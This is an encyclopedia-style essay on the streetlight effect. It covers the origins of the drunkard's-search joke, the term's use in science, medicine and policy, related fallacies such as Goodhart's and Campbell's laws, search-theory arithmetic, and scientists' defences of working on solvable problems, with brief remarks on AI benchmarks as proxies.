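# The streetlight effect: searching where measurement is easy, in science, policy and AI evaluation

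## Where the story of the lost keys comes from

The streetlight effect is the tendency to look for something where looking is easy rather than where it is likely to be. People sometimes use the term for a literal search, but more often for research in which an investigator studies whatever yields clean numbers and then treats the result as an answer about something harder to measure. An older name for it is the drunkard's search. Critics have complained of it in psychology, medicine, economics and public policy, and more recently in the tests that companies and researchers run on artificial intelligence (AI).

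Both names come from a joke. Late at night, a policeman finds a drunk man crawling under a street lamp, looking for his keys. The policeman asks whether this is where he dropped them. The man says no, he dropped them over there in the dark, but he can see much better here. He is right that he can see better under the lamp, but that would help him find the keys only if they were there.

### A newspaper joke of the 1920s

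Much of the evidence about the joke's age comes from people who searched old newspapers for it. Garson O'Toole runs Quote Investigator, a website that traces sayings and anecdotes to their first printings. His *Joke* (2013), a series of posts to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, sets out the versions he had found. The earliest is from the Boston Herald of 24 May 1924. Around midnight, a police officer finds a man searching on his hands and knees in Copley Square. The man lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue, in another part of the city, but is looking in the square because of the light there. The text doesn't describe him as drunk, and the story has no lamp-post or keys. It ran in a column about Tammany, the New York political machine, so the columnist may already have been using it to make a point about politics.

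The drinker appears five years later. *Shaggy Story (1929)* (Bapopik, 2005), an earlier post to the same list, reprinted a Washington Post column of 24 February 1929 about a man "slightly under the influence of a forbidden beverage" (this was during Prohibition). He is scanning the pavement outside a brightly lit theatre for a watch he lost in Rock Creek Park. In October 1932 Boys' Life, the magazine of the Boy Scouts of America, ran the joke without the drinking, as an exchange between a Mr. Sniff and a Mr. Snoop, who has lost a five-dollar bill in the next block.

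O'Toole suggested that tellers made the man drunk to explain his casual attitude to the facts. The dates are consistent with this, since the man is sober in the 1924 version and tipsy in the 1929 one, but they give it little support. A magazine for scouts had other reasons to leave alcohol out, and two early versions are very little evidence for a sequence.

The story included a street lamp by 1942. In Henri-Georges Clouzot's film *L'Assassin habite au 21*, released that year, a policeman questions a man sitting on the strut that holds a street lamp to the wall. The man first claims to be waiting for a bus, then says that he is looking for his matchbox and that the light is better up there. A correspondent had described him to O'Toole as a drunk, but O'Toole, who watched the scene, does not call him one. The newspaper strip Mutt and Jeff used the joke in June 1942, with a lost quarter instead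 of a matchbox.

Evan Esar's 1945 joke dictionary has nearly the whole modern version, with a policeman, a drunk with slurred speech and a gutter under a lamp-post, but the drunk is also looking for a quarter. The folklorist B. A. Botkin, in a 1954 collection that Bapopik cites, has a barfly looking in Times Square for a ten-dollar bill. Of these versions, the ones with keys are the latest. A philosopher's book mentions a house key in 1964, and an Ohio newspaper printed a version with keys in 1972.

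Each detail was in print by the date given here, but earlier examples could still turn up. In April 2013 the earliest version O'Toole knew was the one from Boys' Life, and by 3 May he had traced the joke back another eight years. He and Bapopik also relied heavily on digitised American newspapers, so their searches would miss versions told aloud or printed in another language.

### The claim that it is a Nasreddin story

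That limit matters because many tellers give the joke a much older and more distant origin. They attribute it to Nasreddin, the wise fool of many comic tales from Turkey, Iran and neighbouring countries. The version O'Toole quotes has no policeman and no drink. The Mulla (a title for a religious teacher) loses a ring in his living room, gives up searching the dark room and goes out to look in the courtyard. When his wife asks why, he tells her there is more light outside.

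Idries Shah, who wrote popular books in English on Sufism, the mystical tradition within Islam, told a version of the story in which the lost object is a key. *The Lost Key of Nasruddin* (2020), a short retelling based on Shah's collection, has Nasruddin search the yard for a key that is in the basement. Shah said Sufis use the tale for teaching, and that it is aimed at people who seek enlightenment in exotic places. This differs from its use as a criticism of research methods.

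O'Toole's text of the tale comes from Houman Farzad's *Classic Tales of Mulla Nasreddin*, which a Californian publisher brought out in 1989. The book shows that someone was telling the story about Nasreddin by then, sixty-five years after the Boston Herald printed its version. People often place Nasreddin in the thirteenth century, but that does not establish the age of any particular tale about him, and O'Toole notes that the stories seem to have changed over time.

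The history of Nasreddin in Iran gives more reason for caution. The folklorist Ulrich Marzolph (1995), in *Molla Nasr al-Din in Persia*, shows that he became a popular hero there only from the late nineteenth century. Before that, Persian writers told such stories about Juha, a legendary Arab fool whose name appears in Persian verse as early as the eleventh century. The two characters then merged, and many of Juha's stories became Nasreddin stories. Marzolph mentions two compilers, one French and one Iranian, who did not say precisely where their anecdotes came from. The collections also grew, from 555 items in one published in 1911 to 1,238 in a Russian one of 1986. Better collecting may explain most of the increase, but since stories about other fools were retold about Nasreddin, an American one could well have been too.

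However, the tale that Farzad printed about Nasreddin might have been told about Juha long before. Nothing in the plot needs a street lamp, so people could have told it in any century. Marzolph summarises the three Juha anecdotes in Rumi's *Masnavi*, a thirteenth-century Persian poem, and the ten that the satirist Zakani recorded in the fourteenth century. None of them is the search for the ring, but these are only two authors in a very large tradition. The oldest dated text in this research is still the one from Boston. The Persian story may be older or younger than that, or may have developed independently. Calling it "an old Sufi story" is a guess until someone finds a Persian, Turkish or Arabic text from before 1924, which would show that the idea did not start in America.

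### From joke to term of method

The philosopher Abraham Kaplan used the joke to name an error, "the principle of the drunkard's search", in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), a book on the methods of behavioural science. He applied it first to his own profession. Kaplan distinguished logic-in-use, the reasoning scientists actually do, with its hunches and improvised judgements, from reconstructed logic, the tidy formal version that philosophers write down afterwards. Philosophers of science tended to conflate the two. The formal version is much easier to study, and Kaplan thought that philosophers had come to value it for its own sake when they should have asked how far it helped anyone understand real scientific work.

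He then said that, in his opinion, the same principle also spoiled much of the effort in behavioural science itself. The passage gives no count of misdirected studies to support this.

Kaplan wanted behavioural scientists to do better what they were already doing, not to give up measurement, and he saw no need for quantitative and interpretive work to replace each other. Looking back in 1980, he traced the book to his distress at logical positivism, the school in which he had trained. He thought its members championed science but spent their time on sentences such as "all crows are black" and on whether anyone may justifiably believe that the sun will rise tomorrow. He also listed the drunkard's search beside a second failing, the "law of the instrument", which he illustrated with a child who gets a hammer and starts hitting whatever is in reach. The two failings easily occur together, because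 a researcher with one good technique has a reason to prefer questions that technique can answer.

A decade later, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1975) told the joke in full in *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, a *Partisan Review* essay attacking the habits of computer science. The essay is mainly about the programmer who cannot leave the machine. In the version in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (Weizenbaum, 1976), such a programmer often drops a grand project just when it would require knowledge from outside the computer. Weizenbaum placed this programmer at one end of a continuum, along with many scientists and technologists, because they too believe that science can finally explain every aspect of life. At the other end he placed the scientists, artists, philosophers and religious thinkers who try to understand the world from every possible perspective.

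Weizenbaum says in Partisan Review that science does proceed like the drunk, but that it is useless to blame science for this, because people can find things only where there is some light. He adds that searchers sometimes find a new lamp inside the lit circle. (Noam Chomsky has defended the drunk for much the same reason.) Weizenbaum asks only that scientists remember the darkness outside the circle and try to enlarge the circle.

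Two pages later, Weizenbaum is much harsher about Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research. Simon had argued that an ant is a simple system whose behaviour looks complicated mostly because its surroundings are complicated. He then replaced "ant" with "man" and said he believed the hypothesis held even for the whole man. The evidence Weizenbaum quotes from him came largely from the psychological laboratory, where people solved arithmetic puzzles with letters in place of digits, memorised material, held items in short-term memory and processed visual stimuli. Weizenbaum replied that someone who really wanted to test whether a person's inner life is irrelevant to behaviour might look at people in grief or in the middle of a profound religious experience, which laboratory methods handle badly. On this argument, Simon had put up his own lamp-post and lost his keys elsewhere. In Partisan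 Review, Weizenbaum went on to find a "drunkard's search syndrome" in almost the whole of modern science and technology.

Weizenbaum's criticism of Simon has some force. Short tasks with definite rules are the kind most likely to make human thinking look simple, so success with them is weak support for a claim about the whole person. But Simon stated openly what sort of evidence he had surveyed, and Weizenbaum never describes what one would have to observe in a grieving person for the hypothesis to fail. He therefore shows only that counterevidence might exist where Simon did not look. One disputed example is also not enough to support his verdict on nearly all of science.

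The journalist David Freedman named the error the "streetlight effect" in a 2010 Discover article, *Why Scientific Studies Are So Often Wrong*, taking the label from his own book *Wrong*. In his version of the story, the drunk has lost a wallet. Freedman was mainly concerned with measurements that stand in for what researchers want to know. He opens with a class of drugs that doctors gave to heart-attack patients because the drugs steadied the heartbeat, until cardiologists realised that the drugs were also killing people. Freedman puts the toll at about 56,000 patients a year but cites no study for the figure.

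He accepted that scientists often have little choice, since what matters can be extremely difficult or impossible to measure. He also thought that journals' preference for exciting results does more damage than bad measurement, a concession that weakens part of his own case. To show the extent of the problem in medicine, he reported that John Ioannidis examined 45 of the most prominent medical studies published since 1990 and found that about a third were ultimately refuted. But studies fail for many reasons, and the figure does not show how many of these failed because researchers had measured what was convenient.

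Freedman also uses the term loosely when he includes astronomers among his examples because nobody can put a thermometer in a star. An astronomer who works out a star's temperature from its light is not neglecting a better place to look, so the term needs a stricter definition than Freedman's.

### Target, proxy, coverage, benchmark, evaluation

The *target* of an inquiry is what the inquirer wants to find, know or improve. In the research on vitamin D and cancer that Freedman describes in Discover, the target was whether taking supplements lowers a person's risk of the disease. A *proxy* is a quantity that people measure in place of all or part of the target because it is easier to observe. The investigators in one widely reported study estimated the vitamin D in their subjects' blood from how sunny it was where they lived, without checking either pills or blood.

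*Coverage* is the share of the relevant cases that a search, dataset or test samples. It can be poor even when every measurement is accurate. Studies in the 1990s appeared to show that hormone replacement therapy cut women's risk of heart disease by 50 percent, but a large study in 2002 seemed to show that it raised the risk by 29 percent. According to Freedman, both sets of data were credible, but the women in the earlier studies were somewhat younger and age changes the response to the therapy, so neither result applied to all women.

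The remaining two terms come from AI. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems, such as a thousand chemistry exam questions with an answer key. An *evaluation* is any organised test of an AI system. Evaluations include benchmarks, but also a week in which a team of chemists tries by hand to get dangerous instructions out of a system, or a trial in which volunteers attempt a task with and without the system's help. A benchmark score is usually a proxy. For example, a laboratory that pays for an AI system wants help with its own chemistry, and exam questions cover only some of its chemists' work.

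## What counts as a streetlight effect and what does not

People use the term "streetlight effect" for two errors: looking for the right thing in the wrong place, as the man under the lamp does, and measuring something else because the right thing is hard to measure. The two need different remedies, and a researcher who checks for only one can easily miss the other.

### The wrong place and the wrong measure

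A company searching for a drug target can look in the wrong place. A drug target is a gene, or a protein made from it, on which a drug could act to treat a disease. Biologists know a great deal about some human genes and very little about many others. A company that searches only the well-studied genes is looking for the right kind of thing, and its laboratory work may be excellent, but hardly anyone may have examined the gene that matters.

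*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, an economics paper, presents evidence of a streetlight effect in research into the genetic origins of disease. Diseases for which early work turned up promising genes were 16 percentage points less likely to yield breakthroughs than diseases for which early work failed. One would expect the opposite. The paper's explanation is free-riding. Once one team has produced data on a promising gene, others can use those data cheaply, so fewer of them pay to collect data on other genes. Competition between researchers weakened the effect but did not remove it.

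Diseases differ in many ways, so the economists needed a cause of the uneven data that was unrelated to the diseases themselves. They used the genetic overlap between people and laboratory mice, which makes some genes cheaper to study, so researchers collect data on those first. The method works only if a gene's overlap with mice does not itself affect whether the gene leads to a breakthrough, and a biologist could reasonably question that assumption.

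School tests are the usual example of measuring the wrong thing. Parents and officials want to know how well a school teaches, but they judge it by standardised test scores. *Why Standardized Tests Don't Measure Educational Quality*, published by ASCD, an American association of educators, calls this judging by "the wrong yardstick". The main reason, according to an essay in Education Week (1999), is that the scores at many schools with disadvantaged pupils reflect what children bring to school rather than what they learn there. Likewise, a school with advantaged pupils can look successful while teaching them badly.

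Suppose pupils at one school can answer 40 out of 100 questions when they arrive and 60 when they leave, while pupils at another go from 75 to 80. Ranking the schools by final score puts the second school on top, although pupils at the first gained four times as much.

None of this makes the tests bad. An article in Phi Delta Kappan, an American education magazine, accepts that they may be sound measures of what students know and objects only to using them to judge how well those students were taught. American testing developed as a way to compare test-takers. During the First World War, for example, the government gave its Army Alpha intelligence test to about 1.75 million men. A test that ranks people well can still be a poor guide to how well they were taught, so whether a score is a good proxy depends on what it is used to measure.

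One way to tell the two errors apart is to ask what the same work would show if it were done perfectly. A perfect search of the well-studied genes would settle whether the target is among them but leave the other genes unexamined. Perfect testing of every child in the country would measure precisely what children know, when the question was how well they are taught. Wider coverage therefore corrects the error of place but not the error of measurement. The errors can also occur together, for instance when officials judge teaching by test scores and use only the scores from schools that file them electronically.

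### Three conditions

The looser definitions of the streetlight effect take in far too much. In The GovLab's *Big Data's Streetlight Effect*, an ethnographer who teaches research design defines it as the tendency of researchers "to study what is easy to study". By that standard, a student who picks a thesis topic she can finish in a year is already at fault. A more useful definition has three conditions:

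1. Effort follows ease. People search or measure where it is cheap, quick or familiar to do so.
2. Ease is a poor guide to where the target lies.
3. Someone states the conclusion as if the search had covered the rest as well.

Without the condition about ease, the term would cover every search in the wrong place. Suppose the man in the joke believes he dropped his keys in the park and searches for them there in the dark, while they lie under the lamp. He is looking in the wrong place, but it is the harder place to search. His mistake is a false belief about where the keys fell, which a witness could correct. A witness could not help the man in the original joke, because he already knows where he dropped them.

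Searching where it is easy is a streetlight effect only if ease is a poor guide to where the answer is likely to be, and sometimes it is a good guide. Biologists may know a lot about a gene because it turned out to matter in several diseases. If that explained most of the attention that genes receive, the well-studied genes would be a sensible place to look for a drug target. A critic of a company that searches only those genes therefore needs evidence that attention has followed something else, such as which genes are convenient to study in mice. A company that searched a well-chosen set of genes and then announced that no target existed anywhere would be exaggerating, which is a different fault from the streetlight effect.

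The same condition applies to measurement. A forester who counts a tree's rings to find its age is using a convenient proxy, but it introduces very little error in a climate with marked seasons, where trees generally add one ring a year. Nobody has a comparable reason to think that final test scores rise and fall with the quality of teaching.

Ease of search must be a poor guide to the target's location, judged by the evidence the searcher had or could easily have got. Otherwise, every unlucky search would count as a streetlight effect. The target may still be in the area that is easy to search, as long as that ease gives little reason to expect it there.

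The condition about the conclusion is the most open to dispute. The argument for it is that every study has limits, and most of them are related to convenience. Researchers who test a drug on adults because adults are easier to recruit than children make no mistake in reporting that it works in adults. The mistake is to treat the trial as showing that the drug works in children. A hospital that starts prescribing the drug to children because of the trial has drawn that conclusion too, even if nobody has written it down.

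However, the economics paper on disease genes uses the name without this condition. Researchers who concentrate on a known gene may be aware that others remain unstudied. Each may even be acting sensibly, given what new data cost, while patients lose from the combined result. That is a serious problem, which a funder could address by paying for data on the neglected genes, whereas an overstated conclusion only needs more careful wording.

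A drawback of separating the two is that, under the three conditions, a whole field could neglect the most important part of its subject without committing a streetlight effect, provided everyone in it was candid. Kaplan would probably have objected, because he complained about wasted effort as well as false conclusions. But showing that effort was wasted requires separate evidence that the harder work was feasible and worth the effort. Critics who use one name for both problems often prove that a conclusion was overstated and then assume that the effort was wasted.

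### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and other neighbours

Several other terms describe faults that people confuse with this one. The table shows how each could arise in the same school system.

| Fault | What it consists in | Example from school tests |
|---|---|---|
| Streetlight effect | Ease directs the effort, ease is a poor guide, and the conclusion ignores the gap | Officials rate teaching by final scores because they already have the scores |
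| Goodhart's law | A measure stops tracking its target once people gain by moving the measure | Schools earn bonuses for high scores, so teachers drill likely questions |
| Campbell's law | Use of a measure in decisions corrupts both the measure and the activity it monitors | Teachers drop science experiments to make time for the drill |
| McNamara fallacy | People treat what they do not measure as unimportant | Officials cut music because no test covers it |
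| Selection bias | The sample differs systematically from the group of interest, whatever the cause | Weaker pupils stay at home on the day of the test |
| Publication bias | Striking results reach print more often than dull ones | Journals accept studies in which a teaching method raised scores and reject the others |
| Law of the instrument | People shape questions to fit a technique they already have | An expert in test statistics turns a question about bullying into one about scores |

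Goodhart's law concerns relationships that held at first and later broke down, whereas a streetlight proxy may never have tracked its target. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, proposed the law in 1975 in a paper on monetary policy. Governments had hoped to steer the economy by setting a target for some measure of money that had moved together with incomes or inflation. According to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, making one figure a target changed how bankers behaved, and the figure soon lost its connection with incomes and inflation. Goodhart's general claim was that a pattern in past statistics is likely to break down when it is used "for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, stresses that these patterns were genuine to begin with but depended heavily on the institutions of the time.

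The better-known version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, appears in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities, *'Improving ratings'*. Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes between them.

Goodhart's law, as the table defines it, requires somebody who responds to the measure, and this is the simplest way to distinguish it from the streetlight effect. Many writers on AI, however, use "Goodhart's law" more broadly. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, two of which require only that someone selects cases by their score.

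They call one of these regressional. Let the measure M equal the goal G plus random noise. Anyone who picks the cases with the highest M picks high values of G, but also high values of noise, so the winners are predictably worse than they look. If G and the noise are independent and both follow a bell curve, and the noise averages zero, the expected value of G for a case that scores m is

μ + [σ²(G) / (σ²(G) + σ²(noise))] × (m − μ),

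where μ is the average and σ² is the variance, a measure of spread. When quality and luck vary equally, a school that scores 20 points above average is on average only 10 points better than average. No teacher has to cheat for this to happen.

The other mechanism, extremal, appears when selection pushes into a range where the old relationship fails. An instrument for measuring wind may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings stop matching the damage the wind does. The remaining two mechanisms involve someone's actions. In one, the regulator's intervention breaks the link, as when a company builds so many windmills that they change the wind it had measured. In the other, people with goals of their own exploit the measure.

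All four involve pressure on the measure, from selection, intervention or gaming. The streetlight effect needs no such pressure, and this difference separates it from them more reliably than whether anyone responds to the measure. An official who reads last year's scores once, rewards nobody and then states that the top school has the best teachers has fully made the error.

Donald Campbell, a founder of programme evaluation (the study of whether public programmes work), reached a similar idea at about the same time as Goodhart. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* in Hungary in May 1974 and published his law in the 1976 paper. The law is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor.

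Campbell goes beyond Goodhart by including harm to the process being measured. *Campbell's Law* repeats his example of police forces whose superiors judge them by the share of crimes solved. Some officers failed to record complaints, which distorted the statistic. Others also corrupted justice by striking bargains in which a burglar got a lighter sentence for confessing to unsolved burglaries, including, in some cases, ones he probably had not committed.

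Campbell also discussed a case that helps separate his law from the streetlight effect. In Texarkana, contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests might well be valuable indicators of general school achievement under normal teaching, but lost this value when scores became the goal. If that is right, no longer tying pay to scores should largely restore the measure. The complaint in Education Week would still apply, because children would continue to bring different advantages to school.

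The McNamara fallacy, named after Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary whom people link with body counts in Vietnam, is different from the streetlight effect. According to Kelleher (2021), in *‘McNamara's’ and Other Fallacies in Dentistry*, Charles Handy popularised the phrase in his book *The Empty Raincoat*, but Daniel Yankelovich had described the fallacy years before. Stavrow, in *The McNamara Fallacy*, quotes Yankelovich's 1972 text, which lists four steps: people measure whatever is easy to measure, disregard the rest or give it an arbitrary number, presume that it is not important, and finally say that it does not exist. Yankelovich called the first step "OK as far as it goes", so he did not object to starting with what is easy.

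The McNamara fallacy is one way to reach an overstated conclusion, but there is another. Suppose a company surveys only its office staff, because they all have email, and learns that they are content. A manager who decides that the views of the warehouse staff don't matter commits the McNamara fallacy. One who cares a great deal about the warehouse staff, but assumes that they feel the same as the office, commits a streetlight effect without it. (Mistaking the measure for the goal itself is a further habit, which accounting researchers call surrogation.)

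Selection bias overlaps with the error of place, because samples chosen for convenience are often skewed. But selection bias can have other causes. Researchers can spend years tracing a representative group of patients and still lose the sickest ones before the study ends. And an error of measurement can occur even when the sample has no selection bias.

Publication bias arises after researchers finish their work, when authors and editors decide what to publish. It can lead to a streetlight effect later if a reviewer reads only the published trials because they are easy to find, then reports on the treatment as though no other trials existed.

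Kaplan's law of the instrument is about skill. The organisational theorist Karl Weick quotes Kaplan's more serious version, in which a scientist formulates problems so that solving them requires "just those techniques in which he himself is especially skilled". Those techniques may be expensive and slow. A specialist in brain scanning might spend a year and a large grant on something a questionnaire would have settled in an afternoon.

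### Hard cases

An astronomer who can observe only visible light will miss objects hidden behind dust, some of which are bright in infrared. If infrared telescopes do not exist yet, she has not chosen optical observation because it is easier. She would be overgeneralising if she claimed to have counted every galaxy in a region, but this would not be a streetlight effect. Once infrared telescopes are available, she meets all three conditions if she keeps using an optical one because it is cheaper and still reports a complete count of a dusty region.

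Ordering a cheap, easy test first becomes a streetlight effect when the doctor draws conclusions about things the test cannot show. Suppose a patient has a swollen knee. An X-ray is quick and shows the bones well, but it does not show a torn ligament. If the X-ray is clear and the doctor rules out most fractures, then orders a scan when the swelling persists, the X-ray was the first stage of a longer search. If the doctor instead tells the patient that nothing is wrong with the knee, that is a streetlight effect. The doctor ordered the same test in both cases, so the choice of test alone is not enough to identify the error.

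Under the definition used here, a researcher who studies only the easy part of a problem and says so does not commit the streetlight effect, as long as her conclusions keep to that part. A warning in the methods section does not help if she overstates the findings in the summary. Other people can also overstate her findings for her. If the makers of a school test accurately say that it measures what pupils know, and a minister then ranks teachers by the scores, the minister is the one committing the streetlight effect.

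## When it makes sense to search where the light is

The man in the joke is wrong to search under the lamp because he knows he dropped his keys somewhere else. But people often tell the joke about searchers who don't know where the thing they're looking for is. The Universe of Disco's *Looking under the lamppost* (2023), a short blog post, distinguishes the two situations. Someone who doesn't know where he lost his wallet is right to start under the lamp, as long as he is prepared to try the dark alley later. Search theory, the mathematics of finding hidden things with the least effort, has a rule for when to start under the lamp and when to leave it.

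### Where to look next

Suppose an object is in one of several places. For each place, the searcher needs to know the probability p that the object is there, the effort c that one look takes, and the *detection probability* q, the chance that one look finds the object if it is there. Since q is usually below 1, a look can miss the object even in the right place.

The searcher should always look next where p × q / c is highest. Black (1965) states the rule in words and specifies that the probability must account for earlier failed looks. Ross, in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, credits the result to David Blackwell. Hall (1976) lists Bellman, Blackwell, Black and Kadane as having found similar rules independently.

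Suppose a man's keys are under the lamp with probability 0.2 and in the dark with probability 0.8. If he searches the right place for an hour, he finds them with probability 0.9 in the light and 0.1 in the dark. Because c is the same for an hour in either place, he can ignore it. His chance of finding the keys in the first hour is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 under the lamp and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 in the dark. He should therefore start under the lamp, even though the keys are probably not there.

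Suppose he finds nothing in the first hour under the lamp. The probability of this was 1 − 0.18 = 0.82, including a 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 probability that the keys were there and he missed them. The probability that the keys are under the lamp is therefore now 0.02 / 0.82, or about 0.024, and the probability that they are in the dark is about 0.976. A second hour at the lamp would succeed with probability 0.022, against 0.098 for an hour in the dark, so he should move. If he keeps failing, he should search the dark for fifteen hours before another hour at the lamp becomes the better choice.

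The table gives the chance that he has found his keys after a given number of hours.

| Policy | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay under the lamp | 18% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Search only the dark | 8% | 15% | 22% | 65% |
| Follow the rule | 18% | 26% | 33% | 82% |

For the first two hours, the drunk is more likely to have found the keys than someone who refuses to look under the lamp. By the third hour he is less likely to have found them, and his chance can never exceed 20 percent.

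Swapping two looks shows why the rule works. An hour at the lamp and an hour in the dark have a combined 26 percent chance of success in either order. But starting at the lamp gives the searcher an 18 percent chance of not needing the second hour, compared with 8 percent if he starts in the dark. When looks take different amounts of effort, look A should come before look B if A's chance of success multiplied by B's effort is greater than B's chance multiplied by A's effort. This is equivalent to comparing chance divided by effort. Any plan that breaks the rule has two consecutive looks that the searcher could swap to reduce the expected effort. Repeated looks in one place become less productive, so the swaps never require him to take a second look there before the first.

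In the joke, the probability that the keys are under the lamp is zero. Searching there scores 0 × 0.9 = 0, searching in the dark scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and the man wastes every hour he spends in the light. With these detection probabilities, he should spend the first hour under the lamp if the chance that the keys are there exceeds one in ten. A drunk man could reasonably put the chance that he has misremembered where he dropped them higher than that. He might have defended his search on those grounds, but he tells the policeman only that he can see better under the lamp.

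The rule takes ease into account, since good light raises q and may lower c. The drunk's mistake is to ignore p. In the example, the keys are probably in the dark, but the lamp is still the right place to start. Searching an easy place when the target is more likely to be elsewhere is therefore not enough to show a streetlight effect. The error is to keep searching under the lamp, or to give up after an hour there and report that the keys are not in the street.

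### What the rule leaves out

Searchers usually have to guess p, and in this example they can guess badly without much harm. Suppose the man believes that the keys are under the lamp with probability 0.99, when the true figure is 0.2. He moves to the dark after three failed hours under the lamp, two more than he should have spent there. If he puts the probability at 0.05 instead, he spends eight hours in the dark before trying the lamp. In both cases he eventually looks in both places. But if he is certain that the keys are under the lamp, he gives the dark a probability of zero and will never search there, however many times he fails.

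The overconfident man recovers quickly because a failed search in good light is strong evidence that the keys are elsewhere, but this depends on his knowing how good the light is. Hall studied searchers who are uncertain about their chance of detection, and found conditions under which a rule of this kind is still the best one. If the man doesn't know q, a failed hour could mean either that the keys are elsewhere or that he is worse at searching than he thought. A researcher whose experiment finds nothing can nearly always blame the equipment or the sample size, so she can keep searching in the same place much longer than he would.

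More seriously, the rule leaves out the option of buying a torch. An hour spent fetching one finds no keys, so the rule ranks it below searching any place with some chance of success. But suppose the keys are in the dark and each hour of searching there has an independent one-in-ten chance of finding them. The search then takes ten hours on average. A torch that raised the chance to one in two would cut this to two hours, or three with the trip to fetch it. *Fast or Slow*, a paper on searches with two modes, models a choice closer to this one. Its searchers can, for example, look for a bomb quickly with a dog or slowly with a metal detector. But they already own both and know in advance how long each takes and how well it detects, whereas a scientist deciding whether to spend five years on a new instrument doesn't know either of these things about it.

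The rule also leaves out any skill the searcher gains by looking, because a failed look in the model changes only the probabilities. Someone who searches under a lamp might learn what keys feel like among gravel, which would help him in the dark. This can justify time in the light even when the keys are certainly elsewhere, provided that the skill carries over and he goes on to use it.

The value of a find also matters. In *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, Ross gives each place its own reward and allows the searcher to give up. His main result is that, under the best strategy, the searcher either looks next in a place with the highest p × q / c or never looks in such a place. A drug company could be right to ignore well-studied genes, even with an excellent chance of finding something among them, if competitors already hold the patents and a find would earn it very little. When all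 the rewards are equal, the best choice is either to look in the highest-scoring place or to stop.

Finally, always searching the easiest place first is dangerous when someone has hidden the target deliberately, unlike the lost keys, because the habit makes the target less likely to be there. A tax inspector who always starts with the records that are easiest to read gives evaders a reason to keep false entries out of them. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) surveys problems of this kind, in which a hider picks the place and wants the search to take as long as possible.

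### Scientists on the drunk's side

The linguist Noam Chomsky said that science is a bit like the drunk who looks under the lamp for a key he lost across the street, and that science "has no other choice".

Chomsky's theory of the mind explains why he would think so. In *Noam Chomsky Is So Anti-Establishment He Disses Himself*, John Horgan describes a 1990 conversation in which Chomsky divided scientific questions into problems, which people could potentially answer, and mysteries, which they cannot. A rat can learn a maze that requires turning left at every second fork, but not one that requires turning left at every prime-numbered fork. Humans are animals too, so Chomsky expected their understanding to have similar limits. He attributed the success of science to a "chance convergence" between the truth about the world and what human minds can grasp. On this view, q, the probability of finding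 an answer when searching in the right place, is zero for some questions, and better tools will not raise it.

If that is right, searching those places is pointless, but nobody can tell in advance which places they are. Chomsky told Horgan that almost every question looked like a mystery before the seventeenth century, when Descartes, Newton and others began to solve some of them. A thinker in 1600 who had set q to zero for the motion of the planets would have been badly wrong. Chomsky said of consciousness and free will that "we don't even have bad ideas", which may have been fair in 1990, but a lack of ideas at one date is weak evidence that none will ever come. He also thought physicists could at best reach a "theory of what they know how to formulate", so anyone who uses his view to excuse a narrow search has to accept equally narrow conclusions.

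Peter Medawar, a British biologist and Nobel laureate, defended choosing solvable problems as a matter of professional judgement, calling research "the art of the soluble". *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble* (Taylor, 1991) quotes the passage, in which he says that nobody admires a scientist for failing at a problem beyond his competence, and that "good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve." This is close to the search rule, since it weighs both importance and the chance of success. Medawar would not have defended picking problems for ease alone. Chemistry World's *Why working on something that's just 'interesting' is not enough* quotes him as saying that anyone who wants to make important discoveries must study important problems. That fits the warning to researchers in the University of Cambridge's *The drunk and the lamppost* against choosing an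 area *just* because the light is better there.

The best objection to Medawar comes from the same passage, where he says that his principle explains why some of the most important problems in biology have not yet appeared on the agenda of practical research. Each biologist may be right to leave such a problem alone, but then nobody works out what would make it soluble. The next section explains why a group of sensible searchers can do worse than it could have done. Scientists also judge what they can solve by the techniques they already have, which biases their estimates towards problems that suit those techniques. Admiration is also a poor measure of what a failed attempt is worth, because others can learn something from a careful failure about where the answer is not, whether or not they admire the person who failed.

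Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent thirty years at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, went further than Medawar. In *You and Your Research*, a 1986 talk published as Hamming (2008), he said that he and his colleagues never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although success at any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. He did not consider these problems important, because he thought a problem's importance depends on whether "you have a reasonable attack", not on its consequences. The evolutionary biologist George Williams similarly wrote in Edge's *What Questions Are You Asking Yourself?* (1998) that a problem has to be soluble to be scientifically important. His example of a problem that fails this test was how many angels can dance on a pinhead.

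Hamming's definition implies that a fatal disease is not an important problem if no one knows how to attack it, and that a field that ignores the disease neglects nothing important. It is clearer to judge separately how much an answer would be worth and how likely anyone is to get one. A doctor can then say that the disease matters enormously and that a large research programme would be premature.

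Hamming still thought about problems he had no way to attack. He complained that the average scientist spends almost all his time on problems that he believes are neither important nor likely to lead to important ones. Great scientists, by his account, keep between 10 and 20 important problems in mind and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them. He spent his own Friday afternoons on large questions, such as how computers would change science. He also repeated a friend's story, which he said he could not vouch for, about physicists at Berkeley who had gathered data that would have revealed nuclear fission but were too busy building more equipment to analyse it. His other evidence is mostly recollection of colleagues, so it supports sensible advice better than it supports a general law of discovery. The advice answers part of the objection to Medawar because it gives scientists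 something to do about a problem before they can study it.

*In Defense of the Streetlight*, a post on the physicist's blog 4gravitons, is the most direct defence. It begins by admitting that some physics looks strange from outside. String theory is much easier to work with in universes that curve the opposite way from ours, so physicists write proofs about those. Physicists in the author's own field spend most of their time on a theory they know cannot describe the real world.

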